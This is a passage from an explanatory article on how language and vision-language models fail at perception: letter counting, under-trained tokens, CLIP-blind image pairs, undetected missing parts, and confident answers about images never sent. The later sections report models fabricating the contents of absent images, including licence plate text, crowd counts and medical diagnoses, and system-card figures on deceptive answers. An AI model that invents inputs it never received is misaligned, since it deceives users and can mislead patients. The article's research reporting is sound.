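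The method takes many tokens. To find the differences between two small pictures made of text characters, GPT-4 wrote 79 tokens on average and found almost none of them, while GPT-5 wrote 6,624 and found nearly all. The method's success also depends on how much reasoning the developer or user allows. On a board game that required finding five stones in a diagonal row, o4-mini scored 97% at its high reasoning setting and 42% at its low one. Some tasks remained hard however long the models reasoned, and GPT-5 got only 40% of its ciphers exactly right.

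More reasoning can also make models perform worse. Hou and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter model on rewriting DNA and protein sequences. It did best with about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, then declined as its reasoning became repetitive. Larni and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-27B, given four worked examples, recognised palindromes less reliably with reasoning switched on (88.6%) than off (95.2%). Boman proposes testing whether a model's count depends on the letters it writes out by inserting a correct or deliberately incorrect spelling into its reasoning and checking whether the count changes accordingly.

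None of these three benchmarks covers the leading models of late 2026. The newest models they include are mid-sized open ones from 2026, such as Qwen3.6-27B, and the newest closed model is GPT-5. Reasoning models were already close to perfect on several short tasks in 2025, so their successors can probably count the letters in an ordinary word when they have room to spell it out. It is less clear whether they can when they answer immediately.

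A correct answer about "strawberry" is weak evidence that a model can perceive letters, because the question is so well known that the model may have memorized the answer. A model that counts letters correctly may also fail other questions about them. GPT-4o could usually count a letter's occurrences, but more than a third of the time it failed to locate the last one.

The limit is clearest in long texts. Larni and colleagues gave models a document of 200 to 500 words and asked for the text between two character positions. The best model, GPT-OSS-20B, returned exactly the right text 6.75% of the time, and no other model exceeded 0.5%. GPT-OSS-20B was 89% accurate at computing how many single-letter changes turn one word into another. Finding a character position in a document requires adding up the lengths of hundreds of tokens, and one mistake shifts every position after it. A model that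 can run code avoids the problem with a one-line program.

### Do models know that they are unreliable here?

Miscounting would do less harm if models expressed doubt when they were likely to be wrong. Measurements of stated confidence on letter tasks are hard to find, and results on other tasks are mixed. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a strong positive relationship between models' stated confidence and their accuracy, with a closer match in reasoning models. But stated confidence varied too little with difficulty. In one test, stated confidence was 80.5% on the easiest level, where accuracy was 92.0%, and it exceeded accuracy on the hardest level.

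*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that in one set of tests, models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points. In the worst cases, a model spread its probability over several answers, a sign of uncertainty, but still described itself as confident. If the same is true when models count letters, a developer could learn more from the spread of a model's probabilities than from asking it how sure it is, but this needs testing.

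The palindrome task in *SyntaxBench* offers an indirect clue. Half of the words were palindromes, and the model had to answer yes or no. Without worked examples, Gemma 4's 31-billion-parameter model correctly rejected every English word that was not a palindrome but recognised only 68.5% of those that were, so about one in four of its "no" answers was wrong. The two-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 recognised 43% of the palindromes. When these models failed to detect the pattern, they tended to report that it was absent. The format gave them no way to express doubt, so the result shows a bias in their answers but not whether they would have admitted uncertainty if asked.

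### Tokens that models barely saw in training

A model can learn which letters a token contains only if the token appears often enough in its training text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) studies tokens that appear too rarely, commonly known as glitch tokens. They arise because developers often build the tokeniser from one collection of text and train the model on another. GPT-2's tokeniser has a single token for "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. GPT-J reused that tokeniser with different training text, and the username became one of its 200 confirmed under-trained tokens. GPT-NeoX, whose tokeniser was built from the model's training data, had only 10.

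Byte-pair encoding adds to the problem because it keeps intermediate tokens. To build a token for a long username, it first creates tokens for parts of the name, and these stay in the vocabulary although the tokeniser rarely produces them again. Land and Bartolo found that typically between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary was under-trained.

In models that keep separate embedding tables for input and output, training changes a token's input embedding mainly when the token occurs in the training text. The embedding of a token that never occurs therefore stays near its small starting value, or shrinks further if the developers use weight decay, which steadily pulls values towards zero. Land and Bartolo used unusually small embeddings to find tokens that might have been missing from the training text, and then checked whether the model could repeat each one.

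As weight decay shrinks the embeddings of unused tokens towards zero, the embeddings become more alike. The tokens still have different numbers and decode to different text, but the model receives nearly the same values for each of them. This changes the gap from recoded input to something close to merged inputs, and the merging happens one step after the tokeniser.

A model may respond to such a token with gibberish, which alerts the user, but a fluent answer to the wrong question is harder to catch. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "fortawesome", a single token. When they wrote it with a space, as "fort awesome", the model described a library of icons for websites. Without the space, it described a game about building forts.

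Tang and colleagues asked ten open models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Each model failed at least one of these tasks on between 12% and 20% of its tokens. These figures include ordinary miscounting, so they overstate the number of glitch tokens in Land and Bartolo's sense. Failures to repeat the token are more serious, and they affected roughly 7% to 10% of each vocabulary. That is still far above Land and Bartolo's estimate, mainly because they counted a token only if the model gave it a probability below 1% in every prompt they tried.

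The failures also affected tasks other than spelling. For each of five of the models, Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 failing tokens and asked the model to answer a question about the name, copy it exactly and complete a piece of code that contained it. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7% of the tokens.

The failures usually came from the tokens rather than the text they encode. Tang and colleagues replaced each failing token with a sequence of other tokens that decodes to exactly the same characters, choosing each sequence by trial. On average, 85.1% of the failing tokens then passed all three tests. Splitting every token into single characters repaired at most 54% in the three models where they tried it, which again suggests that separating the letters does not always solve the problem.

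Tang and colleagues also cite user reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, though individual reports don't show how common these tokens are. Outsiders cannot inspect the embeddings of these closed models, so they have to find glitch tokens by prompting, one string at a time.

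## Images that a model cannot tell apart

Image processing discards detail at several points, and no later layer can recover it. Text is different because ordinary tokenisation preserves every letter, so a model can learn how words are spelled.

### What each step discards

LLaVA, an open vision-language model from 2023, has a simple design that makes the loss of detail easy to follow. It receives square images of 224 or 336 pixels a side, depending on the version. If a user sends the 336-pixel version a street photo 4,000 pixels wide, the photo shrinks about twelvefold, and a shop sign 120 pixels wide becomes 10 pixels wide. If the sign has ten letters, each is one pixel wide and illegible.

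Next, the encoder divides the picture into 576 patches, 24 across and 24 down, each measuring 14 by 14 pixels. This step need not lose any information, because a patch consists of 588 numbers (196 pixels with three colour values each) and the encoder represents it with 1,024. But the sign is now narrower than a patch, so its letters share a patch or two with the wall around them.

The encoder's layers then recompute each row using the others, and the encoder's training determines which differences between pictures survive. LLaVA's projection into the language model keeps one row per patch. Gemma 4 pools nine patches into one row but starts from a much larger picture. At its highest setting, the same sign would be about 55 pixels wide, slightly wider than the area one pooled row covers.

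With video, much of the information is lost before any of this, because models usually receive only a sample of the frames. *Video-MME-v2* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, lists results for several open models given 64 frames per video and for one tested with both 64 and 512. Spread evenly over a ten-minute video, 64 frames are 9.4 seconds apart. A warning light that comes on for two seconds has a 79% chance of falling between two frames, in which case the model receives the same input as if the light had stayed off. With 512 frames, 1.2 seconds apart, the light would always appear at least once. Yet the model tested at both settings, a version of Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters, scored only two to four percentage points higher with 512 frames, so skipped frames probably explain few of its errors on that benchmark.

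### Why training on captions merges pictures

LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained to match pictures with their captions. At each training step, CLIP turns a batch of pictures and captions into rows of numbers and compares every picture with every caption. If s(i, j) is the scaled similarity between picture i and caption j, the penalty for picture i is

penalty = −log [ exp(s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)) ]

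The penalty is low when the picture is much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch.

Suppose a batch contains photos of a dog, a cake and a bridge, and the dog's caption is "a dog on the grass". To keep the penalty low, the encoder has to separate dogs from cakes and bridges. But an encoder that gives the same code to a dog facing left and a dog facing right does as well in training as one that separates them, because the penalty depends on the pixels only through their codes' similarities to captions, and the captions don't mention direction. Training also pulls both dogs' codes towards the code of the same caption, and therefore towards each other.

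The encoder may still preserve the direction, because some captions mention it and an encoder may keep details that nothing in its training rewards. Researchers have to measure whether CLIP encodes different real photos alike.

### CLIP-blind pairs

Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched two large photo collections for pairs that look different but that CLIP encodes alike. They used DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without text, to judge whether two photos looked different. They kept pairs whose similarity was above 0.95 according to CLIP and below 0.6 according to DINOv2, where 1 means the two encodings point in the same direction. They called these CLIP-blind pairs.

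The MMVP benchmark contains 150 pairs of such images, with a simple question about each picture, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, which random guessing achieves 25% of the time. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, so they got at least 91% of the pairs right. Of the models tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25%.

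The 25% line is also the most a model can expect to score on pairs of pictures with identical codes. If it receives the same question about each picture, it will answer "left" with the same probability, p, both times. When the correct answers are "left" for one and "right" for the other, it gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%. A model that always gives the same answer to both scores zero. The original LLaVA scored 5.5%, about what we would expect if it usually gave the same answer twice. However, a model that ignored the pictures could score the same, so this result alone does not show that the encoder was at fault.

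Tong and colleagues found two more pieces of evidence that the encoder was at fault. They sorted the questions into nine types, such as orientation and counting, and found that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP's encoder, did worst on the types on which CLIP itself did badly (correlations above 0.7). They also found that adding rows from a second encoder, DINOv2, to those from CLIP raised LLaVA's score from 5.5% to 16.7%. A sharper picture with more CLIP rows raised it only to 6.0%, so the gain came from the second encoder and not the extra rows. In LLaVA-1.5, though, adding DINOv2 raised the score only from 24.7% to 28.0%.

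Larger encoders of the same kind did not solve the problem either. Tong and colleagues tested ten encoders, the largest with five billion parameters, on matching pictures to short descriptions. More parameters and training data helped with only two of the nine types, one about colour and appearance and the other about an object's state. The best encoder matched 39.3% of pairs correctly.

Models no longer fail MMVP outright. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) lists GPT-5 as getting 87.7% of questions and 77.3% of pairs right. In *AMVICC*, Basappa, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Scores on pairs ranged from 39.7% for Grok 4 to 84.2% for Llama 3.2 90B. The models averaged 80% on pairs that differed in whether some feature was present, but only 52% on questions about position and 56% on counting.

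A model's expected score on pairs with identical codes is at most 25%, so GPT-5's score of 77.3% implies that it receives different codes for at least about 70% of the pairs. Grok 4's score implies this for only about a fifth. The pictures have been public since early 2024 and may have entered the training data, but a model still needs different codes to recall a different answer for each picture in a pair. The search also compared only one summary code per picture, whereas LLaVA's language model receives hundreds of patch rows, which can differ even when the summary codes are nearly the same. CLIP-blind pairs are therefore better described as nearly merged.

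Models score lower on newer tests of basic perception. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 76.7% of PerceptionBench's questions about where something is, 62.4% of those about counting and 55.5% of those about depth.

### Metamers

CLIP-blind pairs come from a search through existing photos, but researchers can also construct images that a network treats as equivalent. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started with random noise and adjusted its pixels step by step until a network's activations at a chosen layer closely matched those for a natural photo. They called the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different lights that look the same colour to people. A match at one layer carries through to all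 later ones, so the network classifies the metamer as it would the photo.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, such as types of animal or vehicle. Metamers matched at an early layer closely resembled the original photo. Many of those matched at the last layers looked like noise, and people's accuracy fell close to the 6% they would get by guessing. All ten standard vision networks in the main experiments showed this decline, as did two networks that recognise spoken words and several vision networks trained without labels. Training a network to withstand small input changes designed to cause errors made its metamers more recognisable, but never as recognisable as natural photos.

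Much of this merging is specific to each network. Feather and colleagues found that people tended to recognise the same metamers that other networks recognised. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matched pictures to several networks at once, and the resulting metamers looked natural and recognisable even at late layers. A second encoder can therefore separate many inputs that the first one merges, which may be why DINOv2 helped LLaVA.

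Metamers show how different two inputs can be and still produce nearly the same code. Because they can look like noise, which few users upload, they don't tell us how often this happens in practice.

### Missing parts

Inspectors often need to know whether something is missing, such as the guard on a saw. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine widely used models on this kind of question. The researchers edited real photos of ordinary objects to remove one essential part from each, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout, which gave them 452 pairs of original and edited pictures. They showed the model each picture separately and asked whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

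The models correctly answered "not visible" for 39.6% to 70.1% of the edited pictures and were right on 94.2% to 99.8% of the originals. The table compares five of the nine models with three people who answered the same questions without knowing which pictures had been edited. Its last column gives the results after Luo and colleagues showed each model its first answer, added a simulated report that an object detector had failed to find the part, and asked the model to reconsider.

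| | Originals correct | Missing part noticed | After the detector report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 70.1% | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 54.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 46.9% | 62.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5% | 45.1% | 75.0% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 39.6% | 57.7% |
| People | 100% | 97.6% | – |

A system that always answered "visible" would score 100% on the originals, so the near-perfect scores on them are less impressive than they look. An inspector needs to know how far to trust a "visible" answer. If one object in ten lacks the part, a "visible" answer from a model with GPT-6.1 Sol's error rates lowers the chance of a missing part from 10% to 5.6%. The same answer from one of the human annotators lowers it to 0.3%. This somewhat overstates the annotators' reliability, because Luo and colleagues re-edited pictures on which most of the annotators disagreed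 with the intended answer.

The wording of the question doesn't seem to explain the failures. When Luo and colleagues asked five of the models to list every part they could see, without naming the missing one, the models ranked in the same order. After receiving the detector report as outside evidence, the models still made between 44% and 85% of their initial mistakes, depending on the model. All nine models missed the absent part in 73 of the pictures.

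### Encoder or expectation?

Two explanations are plausible when a model answers "visible" even though the handlebar is gone. The encoder may have given the edited picture nearly the same code as the original. Or the code may have reflected the handlebar's absence, but the language model answered from a learned association between bicycles and handlebars.

Luo and colleagues studied the activations of one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which noticed only 29.4% of the missing parts. A probe trained to separate edited pictures from originals succeeded at every layer after the embedding lookup. Given a random edited picture and a random original, the probe ranked them correctly 89% to 94% of the time from the second layer on. When the model had to answer immediately, its own probabilities ranked them correctly 82% of the time. On its face, this means the model's activations contained more information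 than its answers used.

But the probe may have detected the editing rather than the missing part. An image generator redrew 64% of the edited pictures, which can leave faint traces across the whole picture. When Luo and colleagues trained probes on small areas of the picture, probes trained far from the missing part worked as well as those trained where the part had been (0.734 against 0.727, where 0.5 is chance).

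When the instructions told Qwen3-VL-8B that it was a careful visual inspector and should work step by step, it noticed 45.6% of the missing parts, while its false alarms on originals rose from 2.9% to 7.5%. The gap between the two rates grew from 26.5 to 38.1 percentage points. If the edited and original pictures had identical distributions of codes, both rates would have risen equally, so the codes must have contained a difference that the model did not use under the first prompt. This supports the view that expectation partly explains this model's failures, although traces of editing could have contributed here too.

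Tests of three object detectors, programs that search a picture for whatever part the user names, suggest that these errors can occur without a chatbot-style language model to supply an expectation. The best detector ranked an original above an edited picture only 64% of the time, and one still reported the missing part in 74% of the edited pictures. The comparison doesn't rule out the influence of expectations, because a detector can also learn from its training pictures that handlebars go with bicycles.

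A better test would make sure that traces of editing couldn't give the answer away. Luo and colleagues suggest probes with controlled contrasts. For example, researchers could edit two copies of each bicycle photo with the same tool, removing the handlebar from one and repainting it in place in the other. If a probe could then tell the copies apart for bicycles it had not trained on, the encoder would have preserved the information that the handlebar was missing, and researchers could alter that signal inside the model to see whether the answer changed. If no probe succeeded, even on the encoder's own output, the information was more likely lost in the encoder, though a better probe might still find it. Photos of objects with parts physically removed would avoid the editing problem altogether. Nobody has yet run such tests on the nine commercial and open models in the main experiment.

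### Why more reasoning helps less with pictures

Google researchers have found that most of the elementary mistakes leading models still make are mistakes of perception. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, about half a year after they began writing the questions. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repetition and on close variants of the same question.

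Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. The 73% depends partly on how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. At least one of five models had to get each original question wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how often perception fails in everyday use. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar imbalance in different tasks. Of 8,573 failures by 24 models, 53% were errors of perception and 5% were errors of logical reasoning. Most of the rest involved inferring something the picture did not show directly, such as an object hidden behind an obstacle.

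Reasoning can draw on what the model learned in training, but by the data-processing inequality it cannot add information about the picture that the codes and the question lack. With the illegible shop sign, a model might infer from a green cross that the shop is probably a pharmacy. That can be a good guess, but the model would make the same guess if the sign read "CLOSED DOWN".

Reasoning can help when the codes contain the answer, for instance by letting a model go through the mugs one at a time, but it can also strengthen an expectation. On a subset of 179 edited pictures in the missing-parts experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "not visible" 37.4% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 27.9% when it reasoned first. Its false alarms also fell, from 5.6% to 2.8%, so reasoning mainly made it more likely to answer that a part was there.

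Small gains from reasoning can mean either that the encoder lost the information or that the model is bad at using it. To separate these causes, researchers can turn the picture into a written description and have a model solve the problem from that. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) uses this design on abstract puzzles. If a correct description removes the error, the fault lay in perception. *VRIQ* (2026) found that supplying correct descriptions raised accuracy on visual puzzles but left some errors. Even when the strongest models had described a puzzle correctly themselves, they got about 9% to 12% of the answers wrong.

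### When a second look helps

Cropping can recover detail that shrinking removed if the system still has the original file. Suppose a program cuts a region 400 pixels wide around the shop sign from the 4,000-pixel photo and sends only that region to LLaVA's encoder. The sign is now 101 pixels wide instead of 10 and spans seven patches, with about ten pixels for each letter, so the new code contains information that the first did not. If the user's phone had shrunk the photo before sending it, the same crop would enlarge the sign without restoring the lost detail.

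Cropping also helps when the full-size input has kept the detail. A full picture can produce thousands of rows, which makes the few that carry a small detail hard to pick out. In *Zooming without Zooming*, Wei, He and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the benefit of cropping to removing the irrelevant rows. They had strong models write questions and answers about small crops, then trained smaller models to answer the same questions from the full picture. The smaller models became better at fine detail without zooming in, so the full-size input must have kept enough of the detail, which the models had previously failed to use. To measure the remaining gap, they built a test of 845 questions that compares a model's accuracy on the full picture with its accuracy on the relevant crop.

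Cropping helps less when the encoder fails to preserve a difference at any size. If a dog fills the frame and the encoder's output doesn't preserve which way it faces, enlarging the dog changes little. This is consistent with LLaVA improving only slightly on the CLIP-blind pairs when given sharper images. A different encoder is more promising here. For video, the equivalent of cropping is to return to the original file and take more frames from a shorter stretch.

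A model that can zoom still has to choose where to look. A visible smudge on a shop front may prompt it to zoom in, but a warning light that flashed only between two frames leaves no trace for it to follow up. A program can avoid the choice by examining the whole image at high magnification, but this takes more computation. Covering a photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels takes 100 crops of 400 by 300, and at 576 rows per crop, LLaVA would have to process 57,600 rows instead of 576.

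## Missing images: why models answer and how they are taught to decline

When an image upload fails, zooming in can't help, and the model should ask for the picture again. It can notice the failure because the visual tokens are missing. But the leading models of late 2025 usually answered anyway.

### Questions about pictures that nobody sent

Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0, a test of 200 questions that each refer to a picture. The test has ten questions in each of 20 categories, which range from brain scans and skin lesions to licence plates, circuit diagrams, crowds and paintings. The researchers sent each question, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", with no image and no other instructions. If a question also made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image."

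GPT-5 then judged the responses. A response passed if it mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty, and every other response counted as a mirage. A model could therefore pass by inventing a picture and hedging, or fail by refusing for some other reason without mentioning the image. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had an average mirage rate of more than 60% across the categories. Newer versions of a model sometimes had higher rates than older ones.

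Small changes to the prompt made the problem worse. Developers often tell a model to base its statements on the visual evidence, because this improves accuracy when there is an image. When there was no image, the same instruction raised mirage rates to between 90% and 100% for most of the models.

Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt also sharply raised the rates at which models answered as if an image were present. Without the line, models noticed a missing image more often in the consumer chat apps than through the developer interface, which suggests that the companies had added safeguards to the apps. With it, the rates in the apps rose to about the same level as through the developer interface. Because the line is false, the models have some excuse for answering. But a real failed upload can produce the same contradiction if a program records the attachment and then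 loses the file, and a model could still reply that the attachment did not come through.

The models invented detailed descriptions of the missing images. Gemini 3 Pro gave the text of a Texas licence plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The two models would probably have agreed if they had been recalling a known test picture.

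Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a mole, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompts mentioned an attachment and asked for a final diagnosis, which encouraged the model to find something. The Phantom-0 examples had no such prompting, and in one of them GPT-5 reported that a non-existent chest X-ray showed no acute abnormality. False reassurance like this may stop a patient from seeking help, whereas a false alarm about a mole may cause them a week of anxiety.

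### High scores without the images

A mirage can also be correct. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six widely used benchmarks and left the prompts unchanged. On average, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with medical benchmarks near the top.

Part of that share is luck. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80% with images and 60% without them keeps 75% of its accuracy, but random guessing would score 50%. Chance explains less on harder multiple-choice questions. MMMU-Pro contains university-level questions with four options, and its designers removed questions that text-only models could solve. GPT-5.1 still answered 47.9% of the remaining questions correctly without the images.

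The table shows results for three models on three benchmarks. Random guessing would score 25% on MMMU-Pro and 20% on the other two. The last column gives each model's accuracy, with images, after Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without its image. They call this procedure B-Clean.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | With images, after B-Clean |
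|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro: GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro: Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA (medicine): GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA: Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy): GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
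| MicroVQA: Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |

These figures partly contradict the paper's main claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. On MedXpertQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them, and on MicroVQA its gain also exceeded its accuracy without images. The runs behind the main claim may have used different settings. The newest of the three models depended on the images most.

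B-Clean removed about three-quarters of each benchmark, but some of those questions may have been removed because a model guessed correctly, not because the text revealed the answer. If three models guessed independently and at random among five options, at least one would be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so B-Clean would remove nearly half of a sound benchmark. With four options, it would remove 58%.

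After cleaning, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the level of random guessing. B-Clean keeps only questions that the model answered wrongly from the text, so a model that still relies on the text when it has the image will repeat its wrong answers. The low score is therefore a sign that GPT-5.1 made little use of these microscope images, but it does not estimate how the model would do on new questions. Asadi and colleagues recommend B-Clean only for comparing models included in the cleaning. The ranking of those models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

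To test how well a model could answer from text alone, they trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, a language model that cannot process images. It was small enough to train on a single desktop machine. The training data was 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On questions held back from training, the model beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with. It also beat the average radiologist by more than 10%, and it wrote explanations that read like descriptions of real X-rays.

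The small model had seen 100,000 questions of the same kind, so it could learn which options tend to be correct in this benchmark without learning radiology. The radiologists presumably had no such practice. The result shows that a high score on ReXVQA is poor evidence that a system can read an X-ray, and that a convincing description of an image is no evidence that the system received the image.

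### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that can be answered without their image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1 on the three benchmarks in the table. Its accuracy was lower on all three than when they left out the images without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, the model did worse when told to guess in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and the same in two.

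They suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the wording of the question when it treats its answer as a guess, but also exploits patterns in the benchmark that nobody has listed when it behaves as if it had the image. This fits another of their results, that telling Gemini 3 Pro the name of the benchmark improved its accuracy without images, perhaps because the name helped it recall how such questions are usually answered.

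A simpler explanation is that the model puts less work into an answer when it is told to guess. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and Asadi and colleagues describe their proposed mechanism as an inference. Whichever is right, designers who rely on the guessing method will miss some of the questions a model can answer without the image.

### OpenAI's lower figures

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) had reported a much more encouraging result a few months earlier. The test was based on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, with all the charts removed. The older reasoning model o3 gave deceptive answers in 87% of cases, while gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, did so in 9%.

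OpenAI changed its training between the two models. It gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In some tasks a tool was broken, and in others OpenAI had removed important content from the user's request, such as the image a question was about.

The same family of models does so well here and so badly on Phantom-0 most likely because the chart test resembles the training. On AbstentionBench, a broader collection of questions that a model should decline because they are vague or have no answer, gpt-5-thinking declined 53% of the time when it should have, compared with 44% for o3. This improvement is far smaller than the fall from 87% to 9% on the chart test. OpenAI's training seems to have taught the model mainly to recognise situations like those it was trained on, and a question about a missing chart may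 be closer to those than a question about a missing skin lesion.

Prompts also affect the results. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the chart test with a later model, GPT-5.2, and separates prompts with strict rules about the answer's format, such as "Only output an integer", from more relaxed ones.

| | Strict format | Relaxed format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
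| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

A model told to output only an integer can't report a missing chart, so it must either break the format or answer without the chart. GPT-5.2 usually kept to the format. Ahmed and colleagues found the same weakness in an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When they told it to answer directly, the share of blank or wrong pictures that it treated as valid evidence rose from 44.7% to 89.9%. But format explains only part of GPT-5.2's failures, since the model also invented answers to more than half of the relaxed prompts.

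The scoring rules also differ. For GPT-5, OpenAI counted replies classified as deceptive, meaning they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. For GPT-5.2, it counted any attempt to answer. An openly labelled guess could pass the first rule and fail the second, so the rise from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 may not mean that the newer model was worse. Under the rule for Phantom-0, an openly labelled guess would pass, but a confident answer would fail whether or not the model's private reasoning mentioned the missing picture.

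Finally, the 9% applies only to the reasoning version of GPT-5, whereas Asadi and colleagues also tested versions with reasoning switched off. To measure how much each of these differences contributes, researchers would have to run the same version of GPT-5 on both sets of questions and score the replies by both rules. Until then, 9% is best read as the failure rate on one familiar kind of missing image, not a general rate for the model.

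### Results from 2026

The problem persisted in mid-2026. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) measured mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% in 14 vision-language models, on 19,004 samples from ten fields. These rates are not directly comparable with those from Phantom-0 because the samples included unrelated and blank pictures.

Anthropic's models improved on a related test. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's summary of its results for Claude Mythos Preview, the company wrote 500 prompts that referred to a missing attachment or contained an unfilled placeholder. Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing content in 93.8% of cases, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model. It did less well, at 84.8%, on 500 prompts that called for a tool it did not have. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports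 that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs.

Progress has not been steady. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for additional context much less often than GPT-5.2 in a set of health conversations. OpenAI lists this as one of the model's main weaknesses when information may be missing. The conversations test for missing facts, not missing images, but the same habit of asking would help when a patient forgets to attach a photo.

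### What ordinary training rewards

According to Ahmed and colleagues, models learn to answer without looking at the image because of the quantity that training minimises. In ordinary training, a vision-language model receives an image V and a question Q and assigns a probability to the correct answer A. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is close to zero when the model is confident and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong.

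Their first proposition compares two models. One makes the best possible use of both the image and the question. The other ignores the image and makes the best possible use of the question alone. The difference between their average penalties is

penalty without looking − penalty with looking = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question alone nearly determines the answer, this amount is small, and training barely distinguishes a model that uses the image from one that ignores it.

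Suppose a training set contains many chest X-rays with the question "Is there fluid around the lungs?", and the answer is "yes" for 10% of them. A model that reads every X-ray perfectly has a penalty of 0. The best that a model can do without looking is to give "yes" a probability of 10% every time. Measured in bits, its average penalty is

0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.47

If nine out of ten training questions can be answered from their text and the tenth is like this one, the average advantage of using the image shrinks to 0.047 bits per question. Yet a model that never uses the image misses every patient with fluid around the lungs if it always gives its most probable answer. If the answers were split evenly between "yes" and "no", the advantage on the X-ray question would be one bit.

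Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't change this difference. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the usual way of building these models also makes them more likely to ignore the image. Developers start with a language model that already predicts text very well, so it can quickly reduce its training error by using clues in the question. This leaves little error for the visual part to learn from.

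How well the first proposition explains real models depends on how predictable the answers are, which varies widely. In the ten fields that Ahmed and colleagues studied, access to the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. Where the gain is large, a model that ignores its images is much less accurate, so training should discourage it from doing so.

The second proposition applies even to a model that uses images perfectly. The ordinary training set contains no questions with absent or irrelevant images, so the average penalty does not depend on how the model answers such questions. Two models that behave identically on every training example would get the same score, even if one asks for a missing image and the other makes up its contents.

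This much follows from the definition of the penalty. To predict what a model will do instead of asking, Ahmed and colleagues add an assumption, that it averages over the images that its training makes likely for that question:

p(answer | question, no image) = Σ p(answer | question, image) × p(image | question)

where the sum runs over all possible images. This is a form of filling in, which the human visual system also does at the blind spot of each eye.

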